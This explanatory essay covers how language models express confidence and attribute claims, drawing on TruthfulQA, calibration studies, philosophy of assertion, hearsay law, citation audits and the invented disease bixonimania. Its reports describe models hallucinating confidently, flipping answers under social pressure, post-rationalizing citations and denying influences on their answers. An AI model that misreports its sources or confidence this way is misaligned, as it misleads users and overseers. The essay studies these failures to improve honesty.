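*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests models for *imitative falsehoods*, false answers that are likely under their training text. Getting better at prediction can therefore make a model more likely to give these answers. Lin, Hilton and Evans wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly, on subjects from health to superstition. While writing just over half of them, they discarded any that GPT-3 consistently got right.

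The best model gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. But "No comment" counted as truthful, and only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative.

Larger models generally did worse on questions that involved a misconception. When Lin and colleagues asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, and the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better on similarly worded questions that didn't involve a misconception, so the wording probably wasn't the main cause. The researchers also measured the probabilities that models gave to true and false answers written in advance, and no model did significantly better than chance.

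That trend has since reversed. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, published by the benchmark's creators in January 2025, reported that the most capable models now often scored highest and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was probably close to human level. Even models with only pretraining seemed to improve with size, but they scored well below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that later training accounts for much of the progress.

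High TruthfulQA scores are hard to interpret because a system can do well without knowing the facts. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reported that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The test's creators responded with a version that pairs one true answer with one false one. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) then showed that a classifier using only six features of the wording, such as length and the number of negations, could label those answers correctly 68.9% of the time. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, partly because the right response to a misconception is often "No". Namjoo and colleagues released a reduced set of 476 pairs on which the classifier does barely better than chance. *Scalable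 and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) also reports evidence that models have seen the test in training.

Even an honest perfect score on TruthfulQA would address only part of the original worry. Each question comes with a source for the right answer, such as a Wikipedia page, so the test covers only errors that somebody has publicly corrected, and a model can learn those corrections from text too.

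### What can pull confidence towards the truth

The most direct solution is to train the model on questions whose answers someone has checked, and to reward it for a low Brier score. For the ten questions above, this would push the model's confidence in the error from 0.7 towards 0. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which post-training reduced common misconceptions and belief in conspiracy theories. The effect may extend to questions that nobody checked. For example, if popular answers about folk remedies are usually wrong in the checked cases, a model could learn to be less confident in popular answers about other folk remedies.

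Training on checked answers can't correct an error that the checkers share. It also can't supply an isolated fact such as a stranger's birthday, since a thousand checked birthdays don't help predict the next one. But it could teach the model that its guesses about birthdays are usually wrong.

Kalai and colleagues argue that most grading discourages models from acting on that lesson. They trace *hallucination*, or plausible falsehoods, first to pretraining. They prove that a calibrated model would get some arbitrary facts wrong even if its training text contained no errors. The error rate should be at least roughly the share of such facts that appear only once in the text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should give wrong dates for at least about 20% of birthdays. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave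 three different wrong dates.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead. But of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for that answer and no penalty for a wrong one. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits uncertainty. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

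p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, so a guess with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average.

This kind of grading should help most with rare facts, where the model gives every candidate answer a low probability. It is less reliable against popular errors. With a threshold of 0.75, the model would decline all ten of the questions above, which is an improvement. With a threshold of 0.5, it would answer all ten. Based on its own probabilities, it should gain four points, but it would lose ten. If 95% of passages repeated the error, the model would give it even with a threshold of 0.9.

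A model's answers to related questions offer another clue. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 995 questions that a version of Qwen3 had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong name, accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. Giving the same answer every time is evidently a poor sign of how firmly a model holds it. Xu and colleagues proposed a score that also uses questions about neighbouring facts:

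score = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p₀ is how often the model answers the main question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are how often it answers each related question correctly. If the main question asks who was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, the related questions might be about that person's career. Wrong answers from other agents cut Qwen3's accuracy even on facts it had answered consistently, by about 18% for the 35% of those facts with the highest scores and about 29% for the 35% with the lowest.

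The score requires the right answers in advance, so it measures how firmly a model holds a truth and can't show that an answer is false. A developer could adapt the idea by checking whether the model's answers contradict each other. This would work for the claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. The wall is mostly less than ten metres wide and the Moon is about 384,000 km away, so seeing it would be like seeing a human hair from more than two kilometres. If the model can give both figures, they are good reason to doubt the claim, however many people repeat it.

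Consistency among a model's answers is little help in checking a birthday, which has few implications for anything else, and it can't expose an error that belongs to a coherent theory. Doctors who bled patients could explain the practice by an imbalance of the body's humours, so a model trained on their books would give consistent answers despite the error. Xu and colleagues also developed a training method that makes newly learned facts more resistant to misleading context, but they warn that someone could use it to protect false information from correction.

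### How confidence responds to better and worse evidence

A model with good habits should also become more or less confident depending on the passages it reads. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested this by giving GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o questions along with passages of varying quality. These are GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions:

| Passage supplied | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error |
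|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% | 0.195 |
| Accurate | 98.6% | 91.5% | 0.073 |
| About half of the accurate passage | 94.8% | 82.0% | 0.128 |
| Accurate, plus sentences contradicting it | 97.7% | 90.5% | 0.072 |
| False | 87.5% | 67.5% | 0.200 |
| About something else | 86.1% | 70.0% | 0.171 |
| Right answer, reached by luck or bad reasoning | 90.2% | 88.0% | 0.040 |

False passages lowered GPT-4o's confidence by only 5 points, leaving it 20 points too high. Adding contradictory sentences to an accurate passage barely changed either confidence or accuracy, so the model mostly picked out the true sentences.

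The passages with the worst reasoning produced the lowest calibration error. In some, the answer came from a guess or a vague memory, but the researchers had made sure every answer was right. A model that relied on such passages in ordinary use would do much worse. A good calibration score therefore shows that a model's confidence matched its accuracy on a particular test, but not that the model had good grounds for that confidence.

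In another experiment, Kim and colleagues used passages that all contained the right answer and varied whether the source was reputable or anonymous. Both models stated more confidence when the source was reputable but were right more often when it was anonymous.

Newer models also give less weight to hearsay, at least slightly. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked models how likely a conclusion was before and after they read one more sentence. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely. When the prompt presented the sentence as something the model had learned, estimates moved an average of 16 to 29 points in the right direction. Introducing it with "Someone said that" reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of 15 set-ups, including those with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In several set-ups, the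 hearsay wording also made estimates move in the wrong direction more often, so the models weren't simply applying a discount. Jhang doesn't say how large the discount should be, which would depend on who "someone" was.

Models respond more clearly when a prompt states how reliable a source is. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models on questions the models had answered correctly. The models adopted a false answer more often as the stated accuracy of its source rose. This is reasonable, though it led to mistakes here.

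The same study suggests that a model can resist false suggestions simply because it resists suggestions in general. On a mix of questions, some of which the models had first answered incorrectly, Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and a more credible source's suggestion 27% of the time. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5 were 78% and 98%. The experiments recorded the models' answers but not their confidence, so a model that kept its answer might still have become less sure of it.

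A model's stated confidence can also be a poor guide to its accuracy when the evidence is hard to find. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had models answer financial questions from a folder that held either only the relevant files or many others as well. With the extra files, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 83% to 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 85% to 68%. Sánchez reports that models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The automatic grader was imperfect, and several of the study's conclusions depend on it. The documents were mostly reliable, so the models probably erred in finding and combining them.

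Contradictory documents don't necessarily lower a model's stated confidence. *NOVA* (2026) reports that two eight-billion-parameter models stated about the same confidence when they saw a false passage alongside the correct one as when they saw the correct one alone. Adding irrelevant passages made them more confident. But a model's internal probabilities may reflect disagreement that its stated confidence doesn't. In *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026), several open models checked claims separately against PubMed, Google and Wikipedia. The probabilities they gave their verdicts were generally highest when all three sources agreed and lowest when none did. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it supports having a model assess each source separately and report any disagreement alongside its verdict.

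### "I am 70% sure" and "70% of sources say so"

Suppose a model looks up whether an island's ferry runs on winter Sundays, and seven of the ten pages it finds say yes while three say no. The model can report that "70% of sources say so", a description of the pages that anyone with the list can check. It should not say "I am 70% sure" unless it has also considered how good the pages are, because that is a judgement about the ferry.

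When seven of ten pages say a ferry runs and three say it doesn't, the probability that it runs can be far from 70%. Suppose both answers were equally likely beforehand and each page has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of whatever it reports. If all ten pages are independent, the odds that the ferry runs are 4⁷ to 4³, or 256 to 1, which is a probability of 99.6%. If the seven pages all copied one timetable and the other three are independent, the seven count as one page, and the odds are 4 to 4³, or 1 to 16, which is a probability of about 6%.

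Suppose a traveller on the island has to be at work on the mainland on Monday, and she knows the ferry company changed its timetable in October. If the model's answer includes the fact that seven of ten pages list a Sunday ferry, she can ask which pages are older than October and ignore them. If the answer gives only 70% confidence that there is a Sunday ferry, she can't tell whether that figure already accounts for the change. She may lower a figure that already does and leave a day early for no reason, or trust one that doesn't and miss work.

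A model can honestly report what share of sources support a claim only if it has a set of sources to count. When it answers from memory it has none, and its developers have usually removed many duplicates from the training text, so "70% of sources" would be an invented statistic. It could still say that the claim is widespread and give its own confidence separately. For example, a model may recognize that a story about the Great Wall is very common and be nearly certain that it is false.

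## Tracing a claim to its source and saying that it is second-hand

Even when a model is nearly certain of a claim, it has to decide whether to state it outright or say that it is second-hand. It could truthfully write "I have read that" before almost every sentence about the world, but readers would soon stop noticing the words. People face a milder version of this choice when they pass on something they haven't checked, and philosophers disagree about when a person may state such a thing outright.

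### What a speaker needs before making a flat assertion

The best-known account of when one may assert something is Timothy Williamson's *knowledge norm*. Benton, in *Expert Opinion and Second-Hand Knowledge*, quotes it as the rule that one must "assert p only if one knows that p". The norm would explain why "The last train leaves at 10:40, but I don't know whether it does" sounds odd. Rival norms require less, such as a reasonable belief.

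Naming a source lets a model follow the knowledge norm. If the model doesn't know that the footbridge closed in 1987, it can still write that a web page gives that date, because it knows that the page does.

Some philosophers would object that no such norm can apply to a language model, because a model can't assert anything. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) discusses an argument by Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn that an agent can assert only if others can sanction it for breaking the norms, and that nobody can properly sanction current chatbots. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) suggests that the label may not matter, because even if a model produces only "quasi-assertion", people may gain knowledge from it in the same way, as long as its output depends reliably on the information it holds. That seems the right attitude for someone building a system, since a false statement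 about a drug can harm a patient who acts on it whether or not the program was really asserting it.

According to the knowledge norm, a speaker should assert something without qualification only if they know it. Many philosophers think that knowing it is also sufficient. If they are right, a model that knows something second-hand never needs to mention its source.

### The oncologist who relied on a student

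Lackey (2011), in *Assertion and isolated second-hand knowledge*, argued that knowing something isn't always sufficient for properly asserting it. In her main example, Matilda is an experienced oncologist whose patient, Derek, has severe abdominal pain. His scans arrive on her day off, so Nancy, a competent medical student, reviews them. Just before Derek's appointment, Nancy has time to tell Matilda only that he has pancreatic cancer. Matilda then tells Derek, "I am very sorry to tell you this, but you have pancreatic cancer."

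Lackey holds that Matilda knows the diagnosis, because it is correct and Nancy is reliable. But Matilda's knowledge is second-hand and *isolated*, meaning that she knows almost nothing else that bears on the diagnosis. If Derek asks what the scans revealed or how large the tumour is, she can't tell him. Lackey concludes that an expert, speaking as an expert, should not flatly assert isolated second-hand knowledge, because the hearer may expect her to be able to explain or defend it.

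Anderson (2020), in *Knowledge and Assertion*, agrees that Matilda shouldn't have stated the diagnosis but denies that she knows it. He argues that someone who knew it could infer whether Derek needs surgery and whether the cancer might spread. This is a very high standard for knowledge. It seems to imply that Derek still doesn't know he has cancer after a doctor with all the results tells him, since he can't draw those inferences either.

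Benton changes the example so that Nancy is a fellow oncologist who sits beside Matilda during the appointment. Matilda says the same words on the same evidence, yet nothing seems wrong, because Nancy can answer Derek's questions. So the fault in the original case can't lie in Matilda's evidence. At most, Derek can expect that somebody in the conversation can explain the diagnosis. Benton also thinks Matilda could have avoided the problem on her own by adding that she hadn't yet reviewed the results and would go through them with Derek soon. Lackey disagrees and says Derek could still rightly resent the flat diagnosis.

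Bird and Hills (2024), in *Expert Assertion and Knowledge*, reject Lackey's conclusion altogether, mainly because science couldn't work under it. During the pandemic, England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, reported infection counts and vaccine results that other people had analysed. The head of a large physics project announces results from teams whose experiments and proofs she hasn't checked. Checking them herself would take weeks and probably be less reliable than the teams' own checks.

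Lackey's rule also leads to a strange conversation. Matilda isn't an expert on how reliable her colleagues are, so the rule lets her say that Nancy knows Derek has cancer. It also lets her say that whatever Nancy knows is true. But it forbids her to draw the obvious conclusion and tell Derek that he has cancer.

Bird and Hills trace the feeling that something is wrong to the relationship between speaker and hearer. If a committee invites a NASA manager to explain why a space shuttle broke up, it expects him to have studied the accident, and will feel cheated if he merely repeats what a co-worker told him that morning. It would not expect such preparation from an expert whom the chair called on from the audience at the last minute. They add that when the manager relies on a co-worker, the committee may learn the truth without being in a position to know that it has, because his credentials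 show that he is good at engineering, but not that he is good at choosing whom to believe.

### What follows for a model that people consult as an expert

A text-trained model is in almost the opposite position to Matilda. Its information about pancreatic cancer is all second-hand, but very little of it is isolated. Its training data includes textbooks, trial reports and guidelines, so it can usually explain a general claim and answer questions about it. Lackey's view would therefore permit it to state most well-established medical claims flatly. Benton's patient could get an explanation from the model. Bird and Hills would compare the model to a textbook author, who also asserts a great deal that others discovered.

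But a fluent explanation can mislead people about what the model has examined. If Derek pastes in a radiologist's one-line conclusion, the model can discuss pancreatic cancer at length, and he may think it has assessed his scan. Its knowledge of his case is as isolated as Matilda's, so it should say that it is relying on the radiologist's conclusion and hasn't seen the images. The same applies to a contract the model knows only from a summary, or a program that another AI agent reports having tested.

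A claim the model found on only one page is usually also unconnected to the rest of its information. For example, the model can explain how floods damage bridges, but not how an unnamed author knows that a particular bridge closed in 1987.

The point about credentials applies especially to models. A high score on a medical exam is good evidence that a model can answer exam questions, most of which have settled answers, but weak evidence that it chose well among five websites. Experiments on source reliability suggest that models often choose badly. When an answer depends on such a choice, the user needs to know which source the model chose.

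### How grammar marks hearsay

In some languages, grammar marks how the speaker knows something, which linguists call *evidentiality*. Turkish, for example, has two past-tense endings that differ in this way (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026, *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*). *Ahmet Ali'yi gördü* means that Ahmet saw Ali, and suggests that the speaker witnessed it. *Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş* means that Ahmet apparently or reportedly saw Ali, so the speaker either inferred it or heard about it. If a translator renders both as "Ahmet saw Ali", the difference is missing from the English text used to train a model.

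The choice between the two endings also depends on how much speakers trust the source. Karakaş and Şimşek asked 75 native speakers to complete sentences that all named an outside source. One began "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water", and another "According to the lady next door, the water". When speakers used one of the two endings, they chose the hearsay form 32% of the time after a trusted source and 48% of the time after a less trusted one. All the information was second-hand, so speakers often left out the hearsay ending even where it applied, and they did so more often when the source was trusted.

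Language models were much less consistent. The researchers gave ten of them 200 sentences of this kind. Like people, Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 used the hearsay form more often after less trusted sources (11%) than after trusted ones (1.5%). Orbita, a Turkish model, did the opposite, using it 18.5% of the time after less trusted sources and 32.5% after trusted ones. Several models seldom produced a usable ending. Most of the ten were small, so the results may be weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

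### How courts treat hearsay

Courts are stricter about second-hand claims. Under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. If a witness testifies, "Suneet told me the light was red," Suneet's statement is hearsay when a lawyer uses it to prove that the light was red, but not when she uses it only to prove that Suneet was conscious after the crash. The rules generally exclude hearsay because Suneet isn't under oath, the jury can't watch him speak, and the other side can't cross-examine him about how well he saw the light.

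The exceptions cover statements that people had less reason or opportunity to falsify, and some that a court couldn't otherwise obtain. They include:

- a remark that someone made while still in shock from an event;
- what a patient told a doctor in order to get treatment;
- records that a business made routinely at the time;
- in murder trials and civil cases, what a person who believed they were dying said about the cause.

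When one report contains another, each report needs its own exception to the hearsay rule. If a hospital record includes a patient's account of a crash, the hospital's routine record-keeping supports only the claim that the patient gave that account.

Another exception covers textbooks, so a lawyer may read from a reputable medical text if an expert witness has relied on it or is questioned about it. This resembles Benton's version of the oncologist, since the second-hand claim comes with someone who can explain it. Expert witnesses may also base their opinions on data others collected, if experts in the field would reasonably rely on such data.

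A model can't adopt the general ban on hearsay, because it usually has no witness to call. English civil courts are a better guide. Since the Civil Evidence Act 1995, they have admitted hearsay and weighed it by considering, for example, whether the person made the statement at the time of the event, whether it passed through several people, and whether anyone involved had a motive to misrepresent the facts. These are also good details for a model to include when it reports a claim. A reader learns far more from "The council's minutes from that week record the closure" than from "sources indicate that the bridge closed".

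### Can a model name the documents it learned from?

A model can only name a source that it can identify. In 2024, Khalifa and colleagues taught a model with 1.1 billion parameters to cite its training documents, using 100,000 short documents with identifiers such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". They trained it to cite half the documents and tested it on the other half.

When the identifier appeared only once, at the start or end of a document, the model could answer questions but could rarely cite the right document, apparently because it had linked the identifier to the document as a whole and not to each fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better. The model's first choice was then the right document for 47% of the questions it answered correctly. But the repetition increased the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. A method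 that added less text put the identifier at the end and trained the model to recite the rest of the document before citing it.

The task was also easier than tracing claims to their sources in practice. The software let the model output only identifiers that existed, so it couldn't invent a source. Each fact appeared in exactly one document, whereas thousands of pages date the Seattle World's Fair to 1962, and it isn't clear which a model should name.

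Other methods leave the model as it is and search the training text afterwards. OLMoTrace does this, but it finds only text that the model reproduces word for word. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tested methods that don't depend on exact matches. They wrote 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist, trained nine open models on them, and asked the models questions. Each method then had to rank the articles by how likely they were to support the model's answer.

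To make this harder, the researchers added decoys that kept an article's subject and much of its wording but removed or changed the facts needed for the answer. They also disguised some questions. The table shows how often a correct source appeared among the first ten results. The middle column shows results for the best of 11 existing search methods for each model and type of question, and the last shows results for a ranking program the researchers trained for the task.

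| Type of question | Best existing method | Trained ranking program |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Asked indirectly | 12.0% | 17.7% |

The ranking program is a clear improvement, but an auditor who reads ten documents would still miss the source for nearly a quarter of plain questions and most indirect ones. The test conditions were also unusually favourable, with a few thousand articles and no competing accounts of the same facts. Li and colleagues warn that even a highly ranked document may not have caused the answer.

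### A supporting page and the real origin of an answer

Suppose a model recalls from training that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, writes that, and then searches for a page that supports it. The page it cites may support the claim, but the model would have given the same answer without the page. We can test this by changing the page's date for the fair to 1963 and running the model again. If the model still answers 1962, its answer didn't come from the page.

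Whether a person needs evidence for a claim or the claim's origin depends on what they want to do. A tourist checking whether a date is right needs good evidence for it, wherever the model first got it. A developer who wants to know why a model keeps repeating a false claim needs the origin, because correcting a page the model found later won't change what it learned in training.

Searching for support after giving an answer is also a poor test of whether the answer is true, because many pages repeat popular errors. Suppose a search for agreement succeeds for 99% of true popular claims and 95% of false ones. Finding a page that agrees then has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04, so it is very weak evidence that the claim is true. Searching for the question without assuming an answer is a better test because it can turn up pages that disagree.

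Jonas Wallat and colleagues reported in 2024 that up to 57% of citations in their tests didn't reflect real use of the cited document. They called the habit of attaching citations to an answer the model already favoured "post-rationalization". Asking the model what influenced it may not help. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) examined cases in which a user's suggestion had changed a model's answer, as shown by comparison with counterfactual answers to the same question. Before special training, Qwen3-8B reported no influence in 97% to 98% of these cases. Training the model on its statements to users about what influenced it raised its score to 0.86, where chance is 0.5. So models can learn to report this kind of influence, at least for suggestions made in the conversation. The influence of a document seen in pretraining is harder to check, because removing the document and training the model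 again is expensive.

To be honest about its sources, a model should choose words that match how it got a claim. If it took a date from a page, it can write "According to this page, it opened in 1962." If it recalled the date and then checked the page, it can write "It opened in 1962, and this page gives the same date."

### How accurate citations are

*Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain from the claim to the citation, then to the evidence in the source, and finally to the reader's check. The cited page may not exist, or it may not support the claim.

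Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang audited four AI search engines in 2023. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences in their answers, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence beside them. Answers that people found more useful tended to have worse citations, perhaps because an answer that stays close to its sources is less fluent and leaves more out. In a 2025 study of medical questions, Kevin Wu and colleagues found that about 30% of the statements GPT-4o made with web search had no support in the sources it cited. Current systems may well do better, but these results give developers good reason to measure citation accuracy rather than assume it.

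A bad citation may be worse than none. Clark and colleagues cite an experiment in which citations increased people's trust in an answer even when the researchers had picked them at random. Presumably few users opened the links, so the developer has to do most of the checking, by having a program open each cited page, find the relevant passage, and judge whether it supports the whole claim. In one common error, the page says only that a food is associated with a disease, but the answer says the food causes it.

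Passing this check shows only that the source makes the claim, not that the claim is right.

### Keeping "he believes that p" apart from "p"

To attribute a claim properly, a model has to keep track of who holds it, even when it is false, without treating it as a fact. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tests this ability. In one type of question, a speaker says "I believe that X" and then asks "Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes whether or not X is true.

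Models often fail to acknowledge that a user believes something when the belief is false. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), Nature Asia's summary of the later journal version of the study, describes a test of 24 models on 13,000 questions. Models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, and tended to correct the user instead. But when the false belief was someone else's, as in "Mary believes that X", the newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6%, compared with 15.5% for older ones. This is encouraging for attribution, which mostly involves other people's claims.

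Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, looked for the cause of the first-person errors. They tested ten open models on 18 phrasings, including "I was told" and "I read online". Accuracy on true claims ranged from 50 points above accuracy on false claims, for "I vaguely remember", to 14 points below, for "I seriously doubt".

The models seemed to be answering whether X was true instead of the question they were asked. When they checked the facts in their written reasoning, they were right about false beliefs only 25% of the time, compared with 76% when they didn't. Telling them not to check the facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81% for phrasings such as "I believe" and "I think", so they evidently had most of the ability already.

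But a blanket instruction of that kind would be a bad default because, as Nguyen and Salim point out, it could also stop a model from correcting a dangerous mistake. It seems better for the model to record the claim and correct it separately. If a patient tells a note-taking assistant that a flu vaccine gave him the flu, the record should include his belief in his own words. The assistant can add, outside the quotation, that injected flu vaccines can't cause flu. Deleting the belief would hide something his doctor needs to know, and recording it as a diagnosis would be worse.

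### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude asks the model to be calibrated and open about its confidence and reasoning, and to follow the evidence even where it conflicts with an official scientific or government body. For a text-trained model, following the evidence usually means preferring some reports to others, which makes it more important to name the reports. The constitution also describes a highly ethical professional as being honest about what they did and didn't do and how confident they are in their conclusions. Matilda could have met that standard by telling Derek that she hadn't seen his scans.

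The constitution recommends that Claude use judgement about which sources to trust. Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of content from low-quality or unreliable websites. It should treat any instructions in such content as information, not commands. The constitution does not explain how Claude should recognize an unreliable site, which is the harder problem.

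OpenAI's Model Spec, in the versions published in 2025, says that a model should express uncertainty when doing so would or should change what the user does, and should take more care when a mistake would have serious consequences. It ranks a confident right answer as best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. So a model shouldn't hedge everything to be safe, because hedging makes a right answer less useful.

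The Model Spec says models should give a fair account of the significant views on contested subjects, particularly those that reliable sources support. It also says to treat web pages and other tool outputs as untrusted by default, but this rule concerns whose instructions a model should follow. A page with no hidden instructions can still contain factual errors, such as a wrong date.

Both documents thus give more detailed guidance on confidence than on attribution. Clark and colleagues examined the two companies' policies and products in 2025 and concluded that users could not adequately specify what kind of sourcing they wanted and could not verify that a model had followed their request.

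### One medical claim, written four ways

Here is a claim about aspirin in four forms. The figures come from a 2009 analysis in *The Lancet* by the Antithrombotic Trialists' Collaboration, a group that pools data from many trials.

| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| Flat | For people who have had a heart attack, daily low-dose aspirin lowers the risk of another. |
| Hedged | For people who have had a heart attack, daily low-dose aspirin probably lowers the risk of another. |
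| Attributed | According to a 2009 analysis in *The Lancet*, aspirin lowers the risk of further heart attacks and strokes in people who have already had one. |
| Attributed with grounds | A 2009 analysis in *The Lancet* pooled 16 trials with about 17,000 people, most of whom had already had a heart attack or stroke. Each year, 6.7% of those assigned aspirin had a serious event such as a heart attack or stroke, compared with 8.2% of the others. Many of the trials predate modern treatments, so the benefit today may be different. |

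The hedged version is the least accurate of the four. The evidence that aspirin helps these patients is strong, and "probably" suggests a doubt that few cardiologists share. A model should use a hedge to show how likely a claim is to be true and an attribution to show whose claim it is. It shouldn't use "probably" to mean "I read this somewhere", because a second-hand claim can be nearly certain.

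The version that states its grounds lets readers find reasons for doubt that they couldn't find in the other versions. A cardiologist can ask how many of the patients took statins, and a patient can weigh the yearly difference of 1.5 percentage points against the risk of bleeding.

A workable rule is to use the shortest form that wouldn't mislead the reader about anything that matters to their decision:

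- **Flat** is enough when the model has good reason to count the claim as known, informed sources don't seriously dispute it, and the reader won't suppose that the model examined something it hasn't.
- **Hedged** is enough when the model has real doubt and no particular source to name, as with a half-remembered detail from training.
- **Attributed** is enough when the claim depends on one source or a few, or when sources disagree, and the reader can judge the source from its name.
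- **Attributed with grounds** is necessary when a mistake would be serious and the name alone doesn't show how the source knows, or when the source is itself passing on hearsay.

A statement can also combine these forms. "The village website gives 1987, but I'd treat that as uncertain" includes both the source of the claim and the model's level of confidence in it. The flat version of the aspirin claim would be enough for a student's general question, but someone deciding whether to stop taking aspirin before an operation needs to know the grounds for the claim and to consult a doctor who knows their case.

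Giving the source and grounds for every claim would make a ten-line answer run to several pages, and readers would have trouble finding the few claims that need their attention. Suppose 10% of a model's claims are shaky. If the model marks 90% of the shaky claims and 10% of the sound ones, a marked claim has a 50% chance of being shaky and an unmarked one has a chance of about 1%. If it marks every claim, each has a 10% chance of being shaky, the same as with no marks at all.

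Vague attributions also cause a problem when the readers are other AI systems. Most models in Jhang's experiment gave less weight to hearsay, so a model that put "Someone said that" in front of every claim would lead those readers to discount its best-supported claims along with its weakest.

Some of the burden of attribution comes from putting every attribution in the sentence itself. In a medical answer, the model can state once at the top that the general statements come from published guidelines and that it hasn't seen the patient's records. For well-established claims, it can provide links for readers who want the source details. A claim that depends on one doubtful page should still have its source in the same sentence, because a reader may copy that sentence without the rest.

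## Keeping false claims from being repeated with more authority

Suppose someone writes on a village forum, "I think the footbridge closed in 1987, but ask my brother", when it closed in 1988. A local history site copies the date without the warning. A chatbot using that site states the date as fact, and then a walking guide prints it. Nobody lied, but this is still *misinformation laundering*, which means repeating a false claim in a way that hides its weak source and makes it look better supported.

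The chatbot didn't need to lie either. Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* that a liar has to consider what is true, while a chatbot has only a model of discourse and produces both true and false sentences without considering which are true. He adds that it represents all discourse in the same way, so only internal weights separate a quotation from any other text. That seems too strong, since models can usually pick out the better source when asked, though they often fail to use that ability when they write an answer.

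Magnus also points out that readers judge writers partly by style. A crank's writing style often makes readers doubt the claim, but a model rewrites it in the same even prose it uses for everything else. The model may also add reasons. According to *Generative AI and health misinformation*, models often give a false health claim a causal explanation and scientific-sounding language.

### An invented eye disease

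Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania to show her students how text gets into language models. She tells the story in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, and Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* adds dates and quotations. The claim went through five steps:

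1. *A weak source publishes it.* In early 2024, her team posted two blog entries and two papers about an eye condition that supposedly came from the blue light of screens. The papers were on a preprint server, which posts research that nobody has reviewed. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", and at least one paper stated that it was entirely made up.
2. *Copies multiply.* The team planted only a few mentions, but on different kinds of site, so they could pass for separate sources.
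3. *A model absorbs or retrieves it.* Chatbots from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI began to mention the disease.
4. *The model leaves out the source and the doubt.* In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini explained that too much blue light causes it.
5. *Others cite it.* A paper in a peer-reviewed journal cited the team's work and described bixonimania as an emerging condition.

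Osmanovic Thunström designed the project around training data, but the disease appeared in chatbots' answers so quickly that they were probably fetching the pages from the web. One of the papers, *Bixonimania* by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), appeared on the server only on 6 May, so Copilot's April answer must have come from the other documents.

The last step is also less certain than it looks, because the journal paper cited a preprint, not a chatbot. Osmanovic Thunström suspects that researchers now take references from AI tools without reading them. That would explain why the journal paper cited a preprint that thanks colleagues on the Starship Enterprise for the use of their lab, but even before chatbots existed, people cited papers they hadn't read.

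When she described only her symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens. This is reassuring for most users, but less so for a patient with an unusual illness who has already ruled out the common explanations.

### Citation chains that create authority

Scientists can launder claims without any help from computers. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, mapped 242 papers, and the 675 citations between them, about one belief. It held that the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease, produce a protein called beta amyloid, which then injures them. Greenberg identified three distortions:

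- *Citation bias*: authors cited the papers that supported the belief and neglected those that weakened it.
- *Amplification*: papers with no data of their own passed the belief on, which multiplied the citations.
- *Invention*: authors cited a paper's hypothesis as if it were a finding.

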